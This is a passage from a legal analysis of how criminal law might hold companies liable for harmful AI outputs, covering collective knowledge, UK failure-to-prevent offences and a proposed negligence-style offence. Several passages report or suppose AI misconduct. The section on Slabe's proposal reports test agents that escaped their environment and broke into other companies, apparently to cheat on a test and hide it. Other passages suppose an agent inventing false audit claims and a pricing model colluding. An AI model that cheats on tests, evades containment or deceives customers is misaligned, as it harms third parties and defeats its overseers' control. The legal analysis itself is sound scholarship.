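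Massachusetts allows prosecutors to combine what different employees knew when a modern statutory crime requires only knowledge. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. Martins Maintenance, Inc.* (2022), a janitor allegedly forced two immigrant women to do his cleaning work and kept most of their pay. The janitor was too junior for his conduct to count as the company's. But one supervisor had found him at work with the women, another had met a woman who was using someone else's name, and managers knew he was recording impossible hours. The court held that this collective knowledge gave probable cause to charge the company with knowingly profiting from forced labour. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof of guilt.

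Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was convicted after one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people. Nyquist and colleagues point out that the judge told the trial jury it could find PG&E wilful only if a particular employee had acted wilfully. Commentators still sometimes cite the conviction as proof that aggregation can go further, and Business Crimes Bulletin's *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) expresses this view in its title. Before the trial, prosecutors did tell the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees, and the judge refused to dismiss the charges on that ground.

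Federal prosecutors have since become less interested in the doctrine. In June 2025, *Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks* described new guidelines for foreign bribery cases that put specific misconduct by individuals ahead of "collective knowledge theories". In December, Galeotti and the deputy attorney general said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual. These policies allow exceptions and don't bind the states. The doctrine remains part of American law, but it seldom decides a criminal case because serious crimes usually require more than knowledge.

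### England's refusal and the corporate manslaughter statute

English courts refused to add together what different employees knew in the case of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have made sure they were closed had left for the bridge, and the captain assumed all was well. Managers ashore had earlier dismissed captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. A public inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

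When relatives challenged the coroner's handling of the inquest, Lord Justice Bingham provisionally accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. But he held that evidence against one defendant could not strengthen the case against another, and that prosecutors had to prove the company's own guilt. At the criminal trial in 1990, Mr Justice Turner also rejected aggregation. He directed the jury to acquit the company because the prosecution had not proved that anyone senior enough to count as the company was guilty.

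In *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)*, the Court of Appeal considered a train crash at Southall that had killed seven people. Prosecutors had charged the train company with manslaughter by gross negligence. They argued that they didn't need to find a guilty person inside the company, because the crime depends on how badly a defendant behaved rather than on their state of mind. The court accepted that they need not prove a state of mind, but held that the identification doctrine still required them to prove that an identified individual had committed the crime.

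Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected. The way senior management organised the activities must be a substantial element of the breach, but no individual has to be guilty of an offence. Jurors may consider whether attitudes, policies and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged or tolerated a failure to follow health and safety law. A court can impose an unlimited fine and order the organisation to publicise its conviction.

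Under the Act, jurors look directly at how the company worked instead of adding together the faults of different employees. On the facts of the *Herald*, they could ask whether a competent ferry company would rely on a captain's assumption that the doors were shut. But the Act covers only deaths, and only where the company owed the victim a duty of care.

### Corporate culture and systems in Australia

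Australia's federal Criminal Code treats negligence differently from more serious kinds of fault. Section 12.4 expressly allows a court deciding whether a company was negligent to view the company's conduct as a whole by combining what any number of its employees, agents and officers did. A company's failure to provide adequate systems for passing information to the people who need it can be evidence of negligence. Australian federal law therefore permits some of the combining that Massachusetts rejected in *Life Care*, but only to prove negligence, so a company does not become reckless because several employees were careless.

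If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, section 12.3 attributes that fault to a company that authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission through the conduct of the company's board or a senior manager. They can also do so by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Corporate culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company, or in the part of it where the offence took place. For example, a bank that pays bonuses to tellers who never delay a customer might have a culture that leads them to skip reports, even if its compliance manual requires them.

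Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions. A company's culture is harder to prove than the existence of an email, and a large company may have many cultures. The provisions also still require conduct by a human offender, because the Code attributes to a company the physical acts of its employees, agents and officers. A court would have to decide whether software could be an "agent" before attributing a chatbot's answer to its developer in this way.

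Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, offers an alternative called systems intentionality, under which a company shows its intentions through the systems it adopts and operates, such as its sales procedures, pay schemes and automated processes. A court infers a system's purpose from its design and what it regularly does. The theory also treats the company as knowing whatever it needs to know for the system to work. If a bank's software keeps charging advice fees to customers whose deaths the bank has recorded, the bank cannot easily call every charge an accident.

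The High Court of Australia considered these ideas in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A training college had removed two checks that protected students from enrolling in unsuitable courses and running up debts, one of them a telephone call to confirm that they wanted to enrol. The college knew that its recruiting agents might sign up unsuitable people, but enrolments had fallen and it wanted more revenue. The court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct. Some of the judges drew on Bant's work, but the case was civil, and the court did not make systems intentionality the general test of corporate fault in criminal law.

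The college resembles a developer that removes a safety filter because the filter turns away too many customers. In both cases, the decision to change the system is good evidence that the company accepted the risk, but much weaker evidence that it wanted the harm. Systems intentionality is a better way to attribute an intention than adding up fragments of employees' knowledge, because it bases the intention on something the company built. Like Diamantis's inference from patterns, though, it would not show an intention to help killers if the system almost always refuses them.

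### The four employees in the launch case

Whether aggregation would be enough to convict the company in the launch case depends on the offence. The first offence in the table is an invented crime of knowingly releasing an assistant that sometimes gives tactical advice about attacks and has no working filter. The others are reckless homicide and intentionally helping a murderer.

| Fact | Knowing release | Reckless homicide | Intentionally helping a murderer |
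|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator recorded a 0.3% failure rate | Proves knowledge that the assistant sometimes gives the advice | Proves awareness of a risk by someone with no say in the launch | A rare failure is not a goal |
| The reviewer saw a flagged account | Not needed | Makes the danger more specific if the account showed a plan for violence | Proves knowledge of a plan at most, not a wish to help |
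| The product manager knew the filter was late | Proves knowledge that the filter was missing | Proves awareness that a precaution was missing | The manager wanted a finished product |
| The senior vice-president approved the launch | Supplies the release | Supplies the risky act, but not awareness of the risk | The senior vice-president wanted a successful launch |
| Result of adding these together | Guilty, if the court adds facts | Not guilty under *Life Care* | Not guilty |

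The company could be guilty of the knowing release only if its employees' knowledge were added together. The evaluator didn't know about the filter and the product manager didn't know the failure rate, so no employee could be guilty alone. If the offence also required wilfulness, prosecutors would need more, such as evidence that the company had ignored complaints that its launch summaries left out test results.

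Reckless homicide is the hardest charge to decide. Prosecutors could argue that recklessness combines awareness of a risk with a decision to take it, and that awareness is a kind of knowledge. They would then combine the evaluator's awareness with the senior vice-president's decision, much as the court in *Harrison* combined one employee's knowledge with another's certification. But *Harrison* was a civil case, and Massachusetts requires the person who acts to have the guilty state of mind. There is good reason for that requirement, because the special blame for recklessness comes from choosing to go ahead despite being aware of the danger, and the senior vice-president never faced that choice.

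Australia's federal rule on negligence fits the same facts better, because the company had no adequate system for getting the failure rate to the person who needed it. The rule would matter only for offences that can be proved by negligence, and homicide falls mainly under state law, where the federal rules have generally not been adopted.

In England, prosecutors might consider corporate manslaughter. The senior vice-president probably counts as senior management, and jurors could ask whether a competent company would approve a launch without seeing test results. But English courts are reluctant to find that a company owes strangers a duty to protect them from someone else's deliberate crime, and the killer's free choice might also break the chain of causation. The statute would apply more easily if the assistant had encouraged a suicidal user to die. The company would probably owe him a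 duty of care because it was supplying him with a service, and his illness might mean that his choice was not free.

### Knowing a failure rate and knowing about a conversation

Even with the four employees' knowledge combined, the company would not have known about the fatal answer, because the evaluator knew only a failure rate. Similarly, a lottery operator is certain that some ticket will win without knowing which one.

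The legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes statistical from individualised knowledge and argues that people who act with only statistical knowledge usually deserve less blame. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that some of its workers will die, but nobody would say it knowingly kills them.

Prosecutors could reply that someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded station need not know who will die. The comparison works for an offence of producing harmful answers, since releasing the assistant to enough people makes some harmful answers practically certain. It doesn't work for homicide, because most recipients of such answers will not attack anyone. If the assistant gave 300 harmful answers and one recipient in 10,000 killed someone as a result, the chance of even one killing would be about 3%, which might be an unjustifiable risk but is far from practical certainty.

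The two kinds of knowledge become more alike as the failure rate rises. In the Shanghai companion app case, nearly all the paying users the police sampled had at least one obscene chat. Developers who had seen such figures could be almost certain that any given paying user would receive obscene material.

Prosecutors might also try to use wilful blindness to prove that the company knew about the fatal conversation. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, but the court took the doctrine from criminal law, and federal courts apply the same test in criminal cases.

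If the senior vice-president had deliberately kept bad test results out of the summary, wilful blindness could establish knowledge of the 0.3% rate. It could not establish knowledge of anything more specific, because it covers only the fact that someone avoided learning.

The reviewer's position is different because the account belonged to a particular user. If the reviewer saw a message announcing a shooting and closed the file to avoid reading the details, wilful blindness could establish knowledge of that user's plan. But a flag alone may not be enough. If monitoring flags 2,000 accounts for violent language and 20 belong to people planning attacks, any one flagged user has a 1% chance of planning an attack, so a reviewer who leaves such an account unopened has probably not avoided a fact they thought highly probable.

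A company might also arrange its departments so that nobody learns too much. Nyquist and colleagues warn that prosecutors may treat deliberate separation as evidence of intent, and cite a court's concern that dishonest tax preparers could escape prosecution by having an innocent employee sign false returns. In the launch case, it would matter whether the summary omitted the failure rate by mistake or because company policy kept such figures from the people who approve launches. Even under such a policy, the company would be avoiding knowledge only of the failure rate, not of the killer's conversation.

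### Logs, test databases and the model itself

*Bank of New England* concerned what employees had learned at work, not what the bank had on file. Whether an AI developer's records count as its knowledge could decide a case in which a killer had described his plan to the developer's AI assistant and no employee had read the conversation.

A test database raises the least difficulty if a person ran the tests or read the results, because a court can rely on what that person knew. Prosecutors took this approach to a faulty database at PG&E's trial. Courthouse News' *PG&E Knew Pipeline Data Was Flawed, Feds Say* reports that they showed jurors emails from employees who had noticed its errors. In one, an engineer complained of "a ton of errors" in the records for several pipelines, including the one that later exploded. In *Martins Maintenance*, the company's time records showed the janitor clocking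 in at two places at once on at least fourteen occasions. These records were useful for a similar reason, because managers also knew about the problem.

Conversation logs are harder to treat as company knowledge because usually nobody has read them. If storing a conversation counted as knowing its contents, a developer could reduce what it knew by deleting its logs. A narrower rule would count a conversation as known once the company's monitoring had marked it as dangerous and sent it to someone whose job was to review it. The company would then have identified the conversation and had a chance to respond, even if the reviewer was away. But under a criminal statute that requires actual knowledge, a court might still insist that someone had opened it. An unread warning is better evidence of negligence than of knowledge. If warnings went unread for months, they would be better evidence of indifference.

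Asil and Wollmann go further and look for knowledge in the model. In their example, a company lets a language model set its prices. Perhaps without the manager's knowledge, the model emails a competitor and offers to raise prices if the competitor does the same. The competitor agrees. Price-fixing is a crime under the Sherman Act, which in such cases requires knowledge of the probable consequences but not a purpose to cause harm. To show that a model could have this knowledge, they told ChatGPT to act as a pricing system in a market with two sellers and asked for one profit-maximising strategy. It recommended collusion. When they asked about the effects, it replied that prices would probably rise and consumers would be worse off.

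One argument is that if courts can use collective knowledge to convict a company without finding one guilty human, they can also do so when a machine has the necessary knowledge. This is a bigger step than it appears, because collective knowledge combines what several people know, and the proposal would also count what a machine knows. The argument also relies on an inaccurate account of *Bank of New England*, a case where two employees did know about both the rules and the withdrawals.

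Asil and Wollmann's experiment is also limited because a model that can explain the effects of collusion when asked has not necessarily taken them into account while setting prices. They also observed that the same prompt sometimes produced a different response. In the launch case, what matters is whether the model registered that this user was planning to kill. General information would prove very little about that, since a model can contain facts about ammunition and crowds just as a library does.

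The conversation could be much better evidence of that. If the user had described his plan and the assistant had adapted its tactics to it, the assistant must have used the information in some sense. Asil and Wollmann point out that American contract law already allows a company's software to make a binding agreement even if no individual knew about it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. So legislators can dispense with human awareness when they want to. But enforcing a contract only holds the company to a bargain, without condemning it for a choice as a conviction for knowingly helping a killer would.

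There is still a reasonable argument for counting what the assistant registered as the company's knowledge. Knowledge matters because it gives someone a chance to stop, and the assistant had the user's plan when a refusal would have helped. The company could have designed it to refuse or to alert a person. But that is a criticism of the design, which a jury could judge without pretending that the company knew about the conversation.

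The difficulty grows when several AI agents share a task. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that such systems create a problem of many hands, as companies do. One agent might read a user's violent plan while sorting messages, and another might answer his question about ammunition without seeing the plan. To find that the company knowingly helped him, a court would first have to treat what each agent registered as the company's knowledge, and then combine the two.

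## Offences of failing to prevent

Unlike attribution and aggregation, the UK's failure-to-prevent offences don't require a guilty mind that a court can treat as the company's. Prosecutors must still prove that someone connected with the company committed a crime (the underlying offence), but not that anyone senior knew about it.

### Bribery, tax evasion and fraud

The first of these offences was failing to prevent bribery, under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010. Suppose a British engineering firm hires a consultant abroad, who bribes an official to win it a contract. Prosecutors don't have to prosecute the consultant, but they must prove that the consultant was associated with the firm and paid the bribe intending to obtain or keep business, or a business advantage, for the firm. The firm is then guilty unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent people associated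 with it from paying bribes.

An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. Courts must consider all the circumstances, so a company can't avoid liability just by calling its agent an independent contractor. Section 7 applies to British companies and partnerships wherever they do business, and to foreign ones that carry on any part of their business in the UK. An American AI developer with a sales office in London would probably be covered.

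Under sections 45 and 46 of the Criminal Finances Act 2017, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it, such as a banker or an accountant, criminally helps a taxpayer evade tax. Section 45 covers British taxes and section 46 foreign ones. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the helper meant to benefit the company, only that the helper was acting as its employee, agent or service provider. The company has a defence if it proves that it had procedures to prevent such help that were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any.

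Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extended the model to fraud from 1 September 2025. A company can be liable if an associated person commits fraud, false accounting or another listed offence, or helps someone else commit one, intending to benefit, directly or indirectly, the company or a client they serve on its behalf. The company has the same defence as in tax cases. The penalty under all three statutes is a fine, which is unlimited in the Crown Court.

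Unlike the other offences, section 199 covers only large organisations. A company is large if it met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A parent company's figures include its whole group. These thresholds suit ordinary businesses better than AI developers, because a new developer with 100 employees, £1 billion in assets and almost no revenue meets only one condition and is therefore exempt, however capable its models are. Ministers can change or remove the thresholds by regulations.

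### Adequate and reasonable procedures

None of the statutes lists the procedures a company needs, but each requires ministers to publish guidance. In 2022 the Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper* compared the guidance on bribery with the guidance on tax evasion and found the same six principles in both:

- Proportionate procedures: a company that sells arms to foreign governments needs more elaborate controls than a village bakery.
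- Top-level commitment: directors take responsibility for preventing the crime.
- Risk assessment: the company works out where and how the crime might happen.
- Due diligence: it checks the people who will act for it.
- Communication: it explains its rules to staff and trains them.
- Monitoring and review: it checks whether the procedures work and changes them if they don't.

The fraud guidance also has six principles, according to Ashfords' *Failure to prevent fraud becomes legal offence in UK* (2025).

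The word "adequate" in the Bribery Act has caused some trouble because it could be read to exclude any procedures that failed to prevent a bribe. A House of Lords committee thought it very unlikely that courts would read the word so strictly. The Law Commission agreed that "adequate" should mean "reasonable in all the circumstances", but recommended that any new offence use that clearer wording, as section 199 now does.

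### How the defence has fared

Only one jury appears to have considered the defence. *The Bribery Act* (Vij and Tarafdar, 2019) identifies *R v Skansen Interiors*, tried at Southwark Crown Court in March 2018, as the first case in which a company raised it. The managing director of Skansen, a refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, had paid a project manager £10,000 to help the firm win contracts worth about £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments, and the company reported them to the police. Skansen's lawyers argued that such a small firm needed no elaborate anti-bribery policy because it had general rules about honesty, controls on payments and contract terms that forbade bribes. The jury convicted the company, but the judge imposed no punishment because it was by then dormant and had no money.

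The verdict suggests that general rules about honesty may not be enough, even for a small company that reports itself.

Other companies have not put the defence to a jury. The first company convicted under section 7 was Sweett Group, a construction consultancy that pleaded guilty in December 2015, according to FSP's *Thumbs up for the Bribery Act*. Many more have made deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend a charge, with a judge's approval, if the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions. The most recent concerns Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier that used agents to pursue public contracts in Oman and Algeria. After an eight-year investigation, the Serious Fraud Office announced on 1 May 2026, in *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*, that Ultra would pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and report on its compliance programme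 every year for three years.

*SFO Announces Deferred Prosecution Agreement With Ultra Electronics* (BCL Solicitors, 2026) counts the Ultra Electronics agreement as the Serious Fraud Office's thirteenth, while *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (New Law Journal, 2026) counts it as the twelfth. Several of these agreements concerned fraud or false accounting rather than failure to prevent bribery. Companies that sign them give up the chance to prove that their procedures were adequate. The agreements therefore give other companies examples of bad procedures, but little idea of how good procedures must be for a jury to acquit.

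Two trials due in 2027 may clarify how these offences apply. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office charged United Insurance Brokers over bribes that intermediaries allegedly paid in Ecuador for reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. The trial is due in June 2027 (Coyle, 2025, *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*). The agency has never before taken a case of failure to prevent bribery to a jury (Chambers, *Anti-Corruption 2026*, 2026); the Crown Prosecution Service brought the case against Skansen. The first prosecution under section 45, against the accountancy firm Bennett Verby, began in August 2025, nearly eight years after the offence came into force. It concerns an alleged fraud involving tax credits for research, and the provisional trial date is 27 September 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

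Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) reports that there was no publicised case under section 199 in its first year in force, and none appears to have followed by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, since the offence covers only frauds committed after it came into force and large investigations take years. Clifford Chance also expects that prosecutors will often find the senior manager rule easier to use. That rule doesn't require an intention to benefit the company, and it covers every offence.

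Supporters can argue that prevention matters more than convictions. FSP report that the House of Lords committee thought section 7 had helped persuade businesses to take ethics seriously. That may well be true, but the number of bribes prevented is much harder to measure than the number of companies that have adopted anti-bribery policies.

### Where the offences miss an AI system

If an accountant knowingly shows a client how to hide income and the client evades tax, the accountant's firm is guilty under section 45 unless it had reasonable procedures. If the firm's chatbot gives the client the same instructions instead, the client still commits a crime and the government loses the same amount of tax, but the firm has probably committed no offence.

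Section 45 applies only if a person associated with the firm criminally helped the client. In an English statute, "person" normally includes a company but not software. The chatbot does perform services for the firm in the everyday sense, and a bold judge might stretch the definition of an associated person to include it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the chatbot committed the underlying offence, and a chatbot can't commit an offence. A developer that rents the chatbot to the firm is a legal person and arguably performs services for the firm. But prosecutors would need to prove that the developer knowingly helped the client, and nobody at the developer knew that the client existed.

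The client has committed an offence but isn't associated with the firm, because clients receive its services rather than perform them. The same is true of a chatbot's users, so a gunman who consults ChatGPT isn't associated with OpenAI. A business that builds its own product on a developer's model is usually also a customer, although one that sells the model on the developer's behalf might be associated with the developer.

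Sometimes no human has committed a crime. In the Law Commission's example, an AI system sends investors false statements without any employee knowing. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and knowledge that the statement is, or might be, untrue. If nobody had either, there was no fraud for the company to prevent.

The list of underlying offences also doesn't cover most unlawful outputs, such as threats, abuse images, encouraging suicide or hacking. Ministers can add to the list in section 199, but only offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already on it, and certain money laundering offences. To cover these outputs, Parliament would therefore have to legislate again and drop or rewrite the requirement of an intended benefit, since no one intends a chatbot's advice to a killer to benefit the company.

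In 2022 the Law Commission rejected a general offence of failing to prevent crime, because companies would have to look for every kind of offence that anybody working for them might commit. It gave ministers the option of an offence of failing to prevent computer misuse, reasoning that employees might hack to benefit their employer and that employers could use technical restrictions to stop them.

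Another of the Commission's options was an offence of failing to prevent neglect in care homes. The Commission thought this offence should not require an intent to benefit the employer, because staff rarely neglect residents for that reason and an employer's decisions about money can still make neglect more likely. Similarly, nobody at an AI developer wants a harmful output, but decisions about cost and speed can make such outputs more common. Both options would still have required a human to be guilty of an offence.

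### An employee who uses AI to defraud

The existing offences apply as usual if a person uses an AI system to commit the underlying offence. Suppose a saleswoman on commission at a large software company tells an AI agent to write to 5,000 small businesses saying that the company's product has passed a security audit, which she knows it failed. She commits fraud as soon as the false statement goes out, even if nobody buys anything. Her main aim may be to earn commission, but she earns it by increasing the company's sales, so she also intends to benefit the company. Whether or not she has been convicted, the company is guilty under section 199 unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures, which might include having someone check messages sent in bulk.

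If she told the agent only to increase sales, and it invented the audit without her knowing, she would not be guilty of fraud and the company would not be guilty under section 199, even though the same false message would reach the same 5,000 businesses. If she read one of the messages on the third day, realised that it was false and left the agent running, she would probably be committing fraud from then on.

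Section 199 gives the company a reason to stop employees from using an agent to lie, but hardly any reason to find out whether the agent makes false statements by itself. If anything, the company is safer when nobody reads the agent's messages. Customers could still sue, and laws on misleading marketing may apply, but this is a poor result for an offence meant to make companies look for fraud.

### Slabe's proposal

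In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes adapting section 199 so that it no longer requires a human offender. The proposal responds to an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally, with reduced safeguards, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, apparently to cheat on the test and hide what they had done. An outside investigation found that about 700 agents had taken part. Hugging Face did not sue, and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage.

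Slabe's offence has two elements and a defence:

1. Conduct by an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company counts as deployment, as does releasing it to the public.
3. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

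The broad definition of deployment is sensible, because a law limited to public products would not have covered agents that OpenAI was only testing.

The requirement that the defendant both developed and deployed the system is more doubtful. Suppose a hospital downloads a model, removes its safeguards and lets it adjust patients' drug doses. Unless modifying a model counts as developing it, prosecutors couldn't charge the hospital. They could charge the developer, who released the model publicly, and the developer would have to prove it had taken reasonable precautions against what the hospital did. It might succeed, but the hospital is the more obvious defendant. A statute could solve this by covering anyone who develops or deploys a system and judging each company's precautions by what it controlled.

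Slabe prefers a new offence to Diamantis's idea of treating the AI system as an employee, partly because a company's precautions make no difference to its guilt under respondeat superior but would be the main issue under the new offence. Slabe describes this offence as essentially one of negligence, with the burden of proof on the defendant, and expects few convictions because the aim is to change how developers behave.

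American law offers some precedent for punishing a company's poor compliance. Slabe cites the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. Prosecutors must prove wilfulness for that crime, whereas a developer could be guilty of Slabe's offence because of an honest but unreasonable mistake.

### Replacing the underlying offence with harm

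The main advantage of Slabe's approach is that prosecutors do not have to match an AI system's conduct to a crime written for people. In the Hugging Face case, they would have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and that the intrusion caused enough harm. They would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended it, or argue about whether an agent can intend something. With 700 agents involved, proving the intrusion and the harm could take considerable technical work, but computer crime investigators already do this kind of work.

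They might still fail on the second point. Slabe accepts that the damage was contained and does not say where the threshold should be. If Congress set it at, say, a death or $10 million in losses, the law might not cover the intrusion that prompted the proposal. By contrast, a person who knowingly gains unauthorised access to a computer commits an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 even if they do no damage. A low threshold would cover more intrusions, but also many minor accidents.

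Crimes that consist of content are a bigger problem. An abuse image is illegal whether or not anyone sees it, and encouraging suicide is an offence in England even if the person encouraged is unharmed. If harm means death, injury or financial loss, a chatbot could produce thousands of such outputs without its developer committing Slabe's offence. Similarly, users of the Shanghai companion app were mostly paying for the obscene chats that led to the developers' convictions, and it would be hard to identify anyone the chats had injured.

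| What happened | Section 199 | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|
| A saleswoman uses her employer's AI agent to send false claims | Covered if her employer is large | Covered if her employer developed the agent and buyers' losses are large enough |
| The agent invents the claims and no employee knows | Not covered, because nobody committed fraud | Covered on the same conditions |
| A user asks for a beach scene and the model returns an abuse image | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the image itself counts as harm |
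| A chatbot urges a suicidal user to die, and he survives unhurt | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Agents break into another company and do little damage | Not covered | Depends on the threshold |

*In every case marked as covered, the company could still avoid conviction by proving its defence.*

Legislators could declare that certain outputs count as harm whatever their consequences. This would work quite well for abuse images, because a court can usually recognise one without knowing what its maker was thinking. It would work less well for threats. *Counterman* requires prosecutors to prove the speaker's state of mind, and a statute without that element would need another way to exclude jokes, song lyrics and dialogue requested by a novelist.

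Alternatively, a statute could keep a list of crimes and apply the offence whenever an AI system did what one of them prohibits, without requiring the fault element. The offence would then still cover crimes that consist of content, but prosecutors would again have to fit an AI system's conduct to definitions written for people, which Slabe wants to avoid.

Defining the offence by harm also makes it wider than the original idea that a company should answer for outputs that would be criminal if a human produced them. Suppose a diagnostic system misses tumours that a careful radiologist would have found, and patients die. A radiologist who makes an ordinary mistake commits no crime, but the system's developer would have to prove in a criminal court that it had been careful. Slabe might accept this, because the developer would be answering for its own failure and not for a crime by the machine.

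But the Law Commission's objection to a general offence of failing to prevent crime then becomes relevant, since a general-purpose chatbot can contribute to almost any kind of harm. The Commission was worried about companies having to supervise everything that thousands of employees might do. The best answer is that a developer has to supervise only one product, or a few, and often tests them for many of these harms already.

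### The reverse burden of proof

Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Under a reverse burden, the defendant must prove a defence, usually on the balance of probabilities. If jurors in a section 199 case think it exactly as likely as not that the company's procedures were reasonable, they must convict. If prosecutors had to prove the procedures were unreasonable, those jurors would have to acquit, and so would jurors who thought the procedures were probably unreasonable but weren't sure.

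Requiring defendants to prove a defence conflicts with the presumption of innocence, which article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. English courts nevertheless allow such reverse burdens if they are justified and proportionate. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords upheld a rule requiring a man who had been drunk in charge of a car to prove that he was unlikely to drive it. In a case decided with it, about membership of a banned terrorist organisation, the judges interpreted a similar rule more narrowly. The defendant only had to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and prosecutors then had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

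Some people the Law Commission consulted wanted prosecutors to bear the burden of proof in failure-to-prevent cases too. They included GC100, a group of senior lawyers at large listed companies, and Alison Saunders, a former head of the Crown Prosecution Service. The Commission defended the reverse burden for four reasons. Prosecutors must first prove the underlying offence beyond reasonable doubt. The company knows best what procedures it had. A conviction for failing to prevent a crime implies less blame than a conviction for the crime itself. Finally, the offence carries no prison sentence, although an unlimited fine and the loss of public contracts can be serious.

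The Commission's point about knowledge is even stronger for AI developers. They hold the training records, test results and conversation logs, which an outsider might need months and extensive expert help to understand. The point about prison applies equally to both offences. But the other two reasons largely cease to apply if harm replaces the underlying offence. Under section 199, prosecutors must prove that somebody committed fraud for the company's benefit before the burden shifts, whereas under Slabe's offence they need only prove that an AI system caused harm, which can happen without anyone having done wrong. There is also no separate, more serious crime that makes the company's failure look minor by comparison. An English court might still accept the reverse burden because the developer holds so much of the evidence, but the argument for it would be weaker than under section 199.

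American law would probably allow an offence that requires the defendant to prove reasonable care. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that a state may make a defendant prove a defence as long as prosecutors prove every element of the crime. Congress could therefore define the offence as causing the harm and treat reasonable care as a defence. The Court warned that this power has limits, and an offence whose elements require so little blame might exceed them.

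The care-provider offence suggests what might happen if prosecutors bore the burden of proof. Since 2015, a care provider in England has been guilty of an offence if a worker ill-treats or wilfully neglects someone and the provider's management of its activities amounted to a gross breach of its duty. Prosecutors must prove the gross breach. In 2022 the Law Commission understood that prosecutors had never brought a case, and thought this requirement might be one reason. The comparison is limited, because the tax offences have always had a reverse burden and prosecutors still took almost eight years to use them.

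A legislature could choose the compromise from the terrorism case. A developer would have to produce some evidence of its precautions, and prosecutors would then have to prove those precautions unreasonable. This would protect a developer whose precautions were arguably good enough. It would also leave prosecutors with the cost and uncertainty of judging safety methods on which experts disagree.

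### The launch case with and without an underlying offence

Section 199 doesn't cover the killing in the launch case. The killer was a customer, none of the four employees committed a crime, murder isn't on the section's list of offences, and nobody intended the advice to benefit the company. But the section might apply if the product manager, knowing that the filter would not be ready, told business customers that it was already working so that they would renew their contracts. That would probably be fraud, and a large company would have to prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. If it couldn't, a court could punish the company for the lie, but not for launching without a filter.

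A death would presumably exceed any threshold in Slabe's offence, and the company both developed and deployed the assistant. Causation is less certain. Slabe's first element requires harm that the system caused, while the defence also mentions harm that it materially assisted or encouraged. If "caused" has its usual meaning in English criminal law, the killer's free choice to attack would probably defeat the prosecution, as the drug user's choice did in *Kennedy*. If material assistance is enough, prosecutors could compare the conversation log with what the killer did. Their case would be strong if he had changed his plan to follow the assistant's advice, but weak if he had settled everything before he asked.

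Once prosecutors had proved this element, the company would have to justify its launch. The division of knowledge among its employees, which helped it against a charge of reckless homicide, would now count against it. Jurors wouldn't need to decide which employees knew what, but they would want to hear why the 0.3% failure rate never reached the senior vice-president, why the company launched without the filter and what happened after monitoring flagged the user's account. Without good answers, the company would probably be convicted.

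Unlike pure attribution, Slabe's defence would give the more careful competitor, with its 0.03% failure rate, a good chance of acquittal. Acquittal would not be certain, because there is no agreed failure rate below which a developer has been reasonable, and jurors would be deciding after someone had died. Slabe writes that a lab which takes safety seriously enough "would have little to worry about". That seems too confident, because the only jury known to have considered a similar defence rejected it.

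The defence would also matter if the killer had hidden his plan and asked only which ammunition fitted his gun. The company could argue, probably correctly, that no reasonable precaution would make an assistant refuse such an ordinary question. But prosecutors could still charge the company without showing that the assistant had any reason to suspect him, and the company would then have to prove in court that it had taken reasonable care.

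A developer that must prove it took care has a reason to test its systems and keep the results, because without records it would have little to show a jury. The launch company's records would help it much less, because the evaluator's figure proves both that somebody tested the assistant and that the company had found the fault before launch.

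## Strict liability for what the system produces

A developer could avoid conviction under Slabe's offence by proving it had been careful. Legislators could go further and make the company criminally liable for its system's unlawful output, whatever anyone there knew or did.

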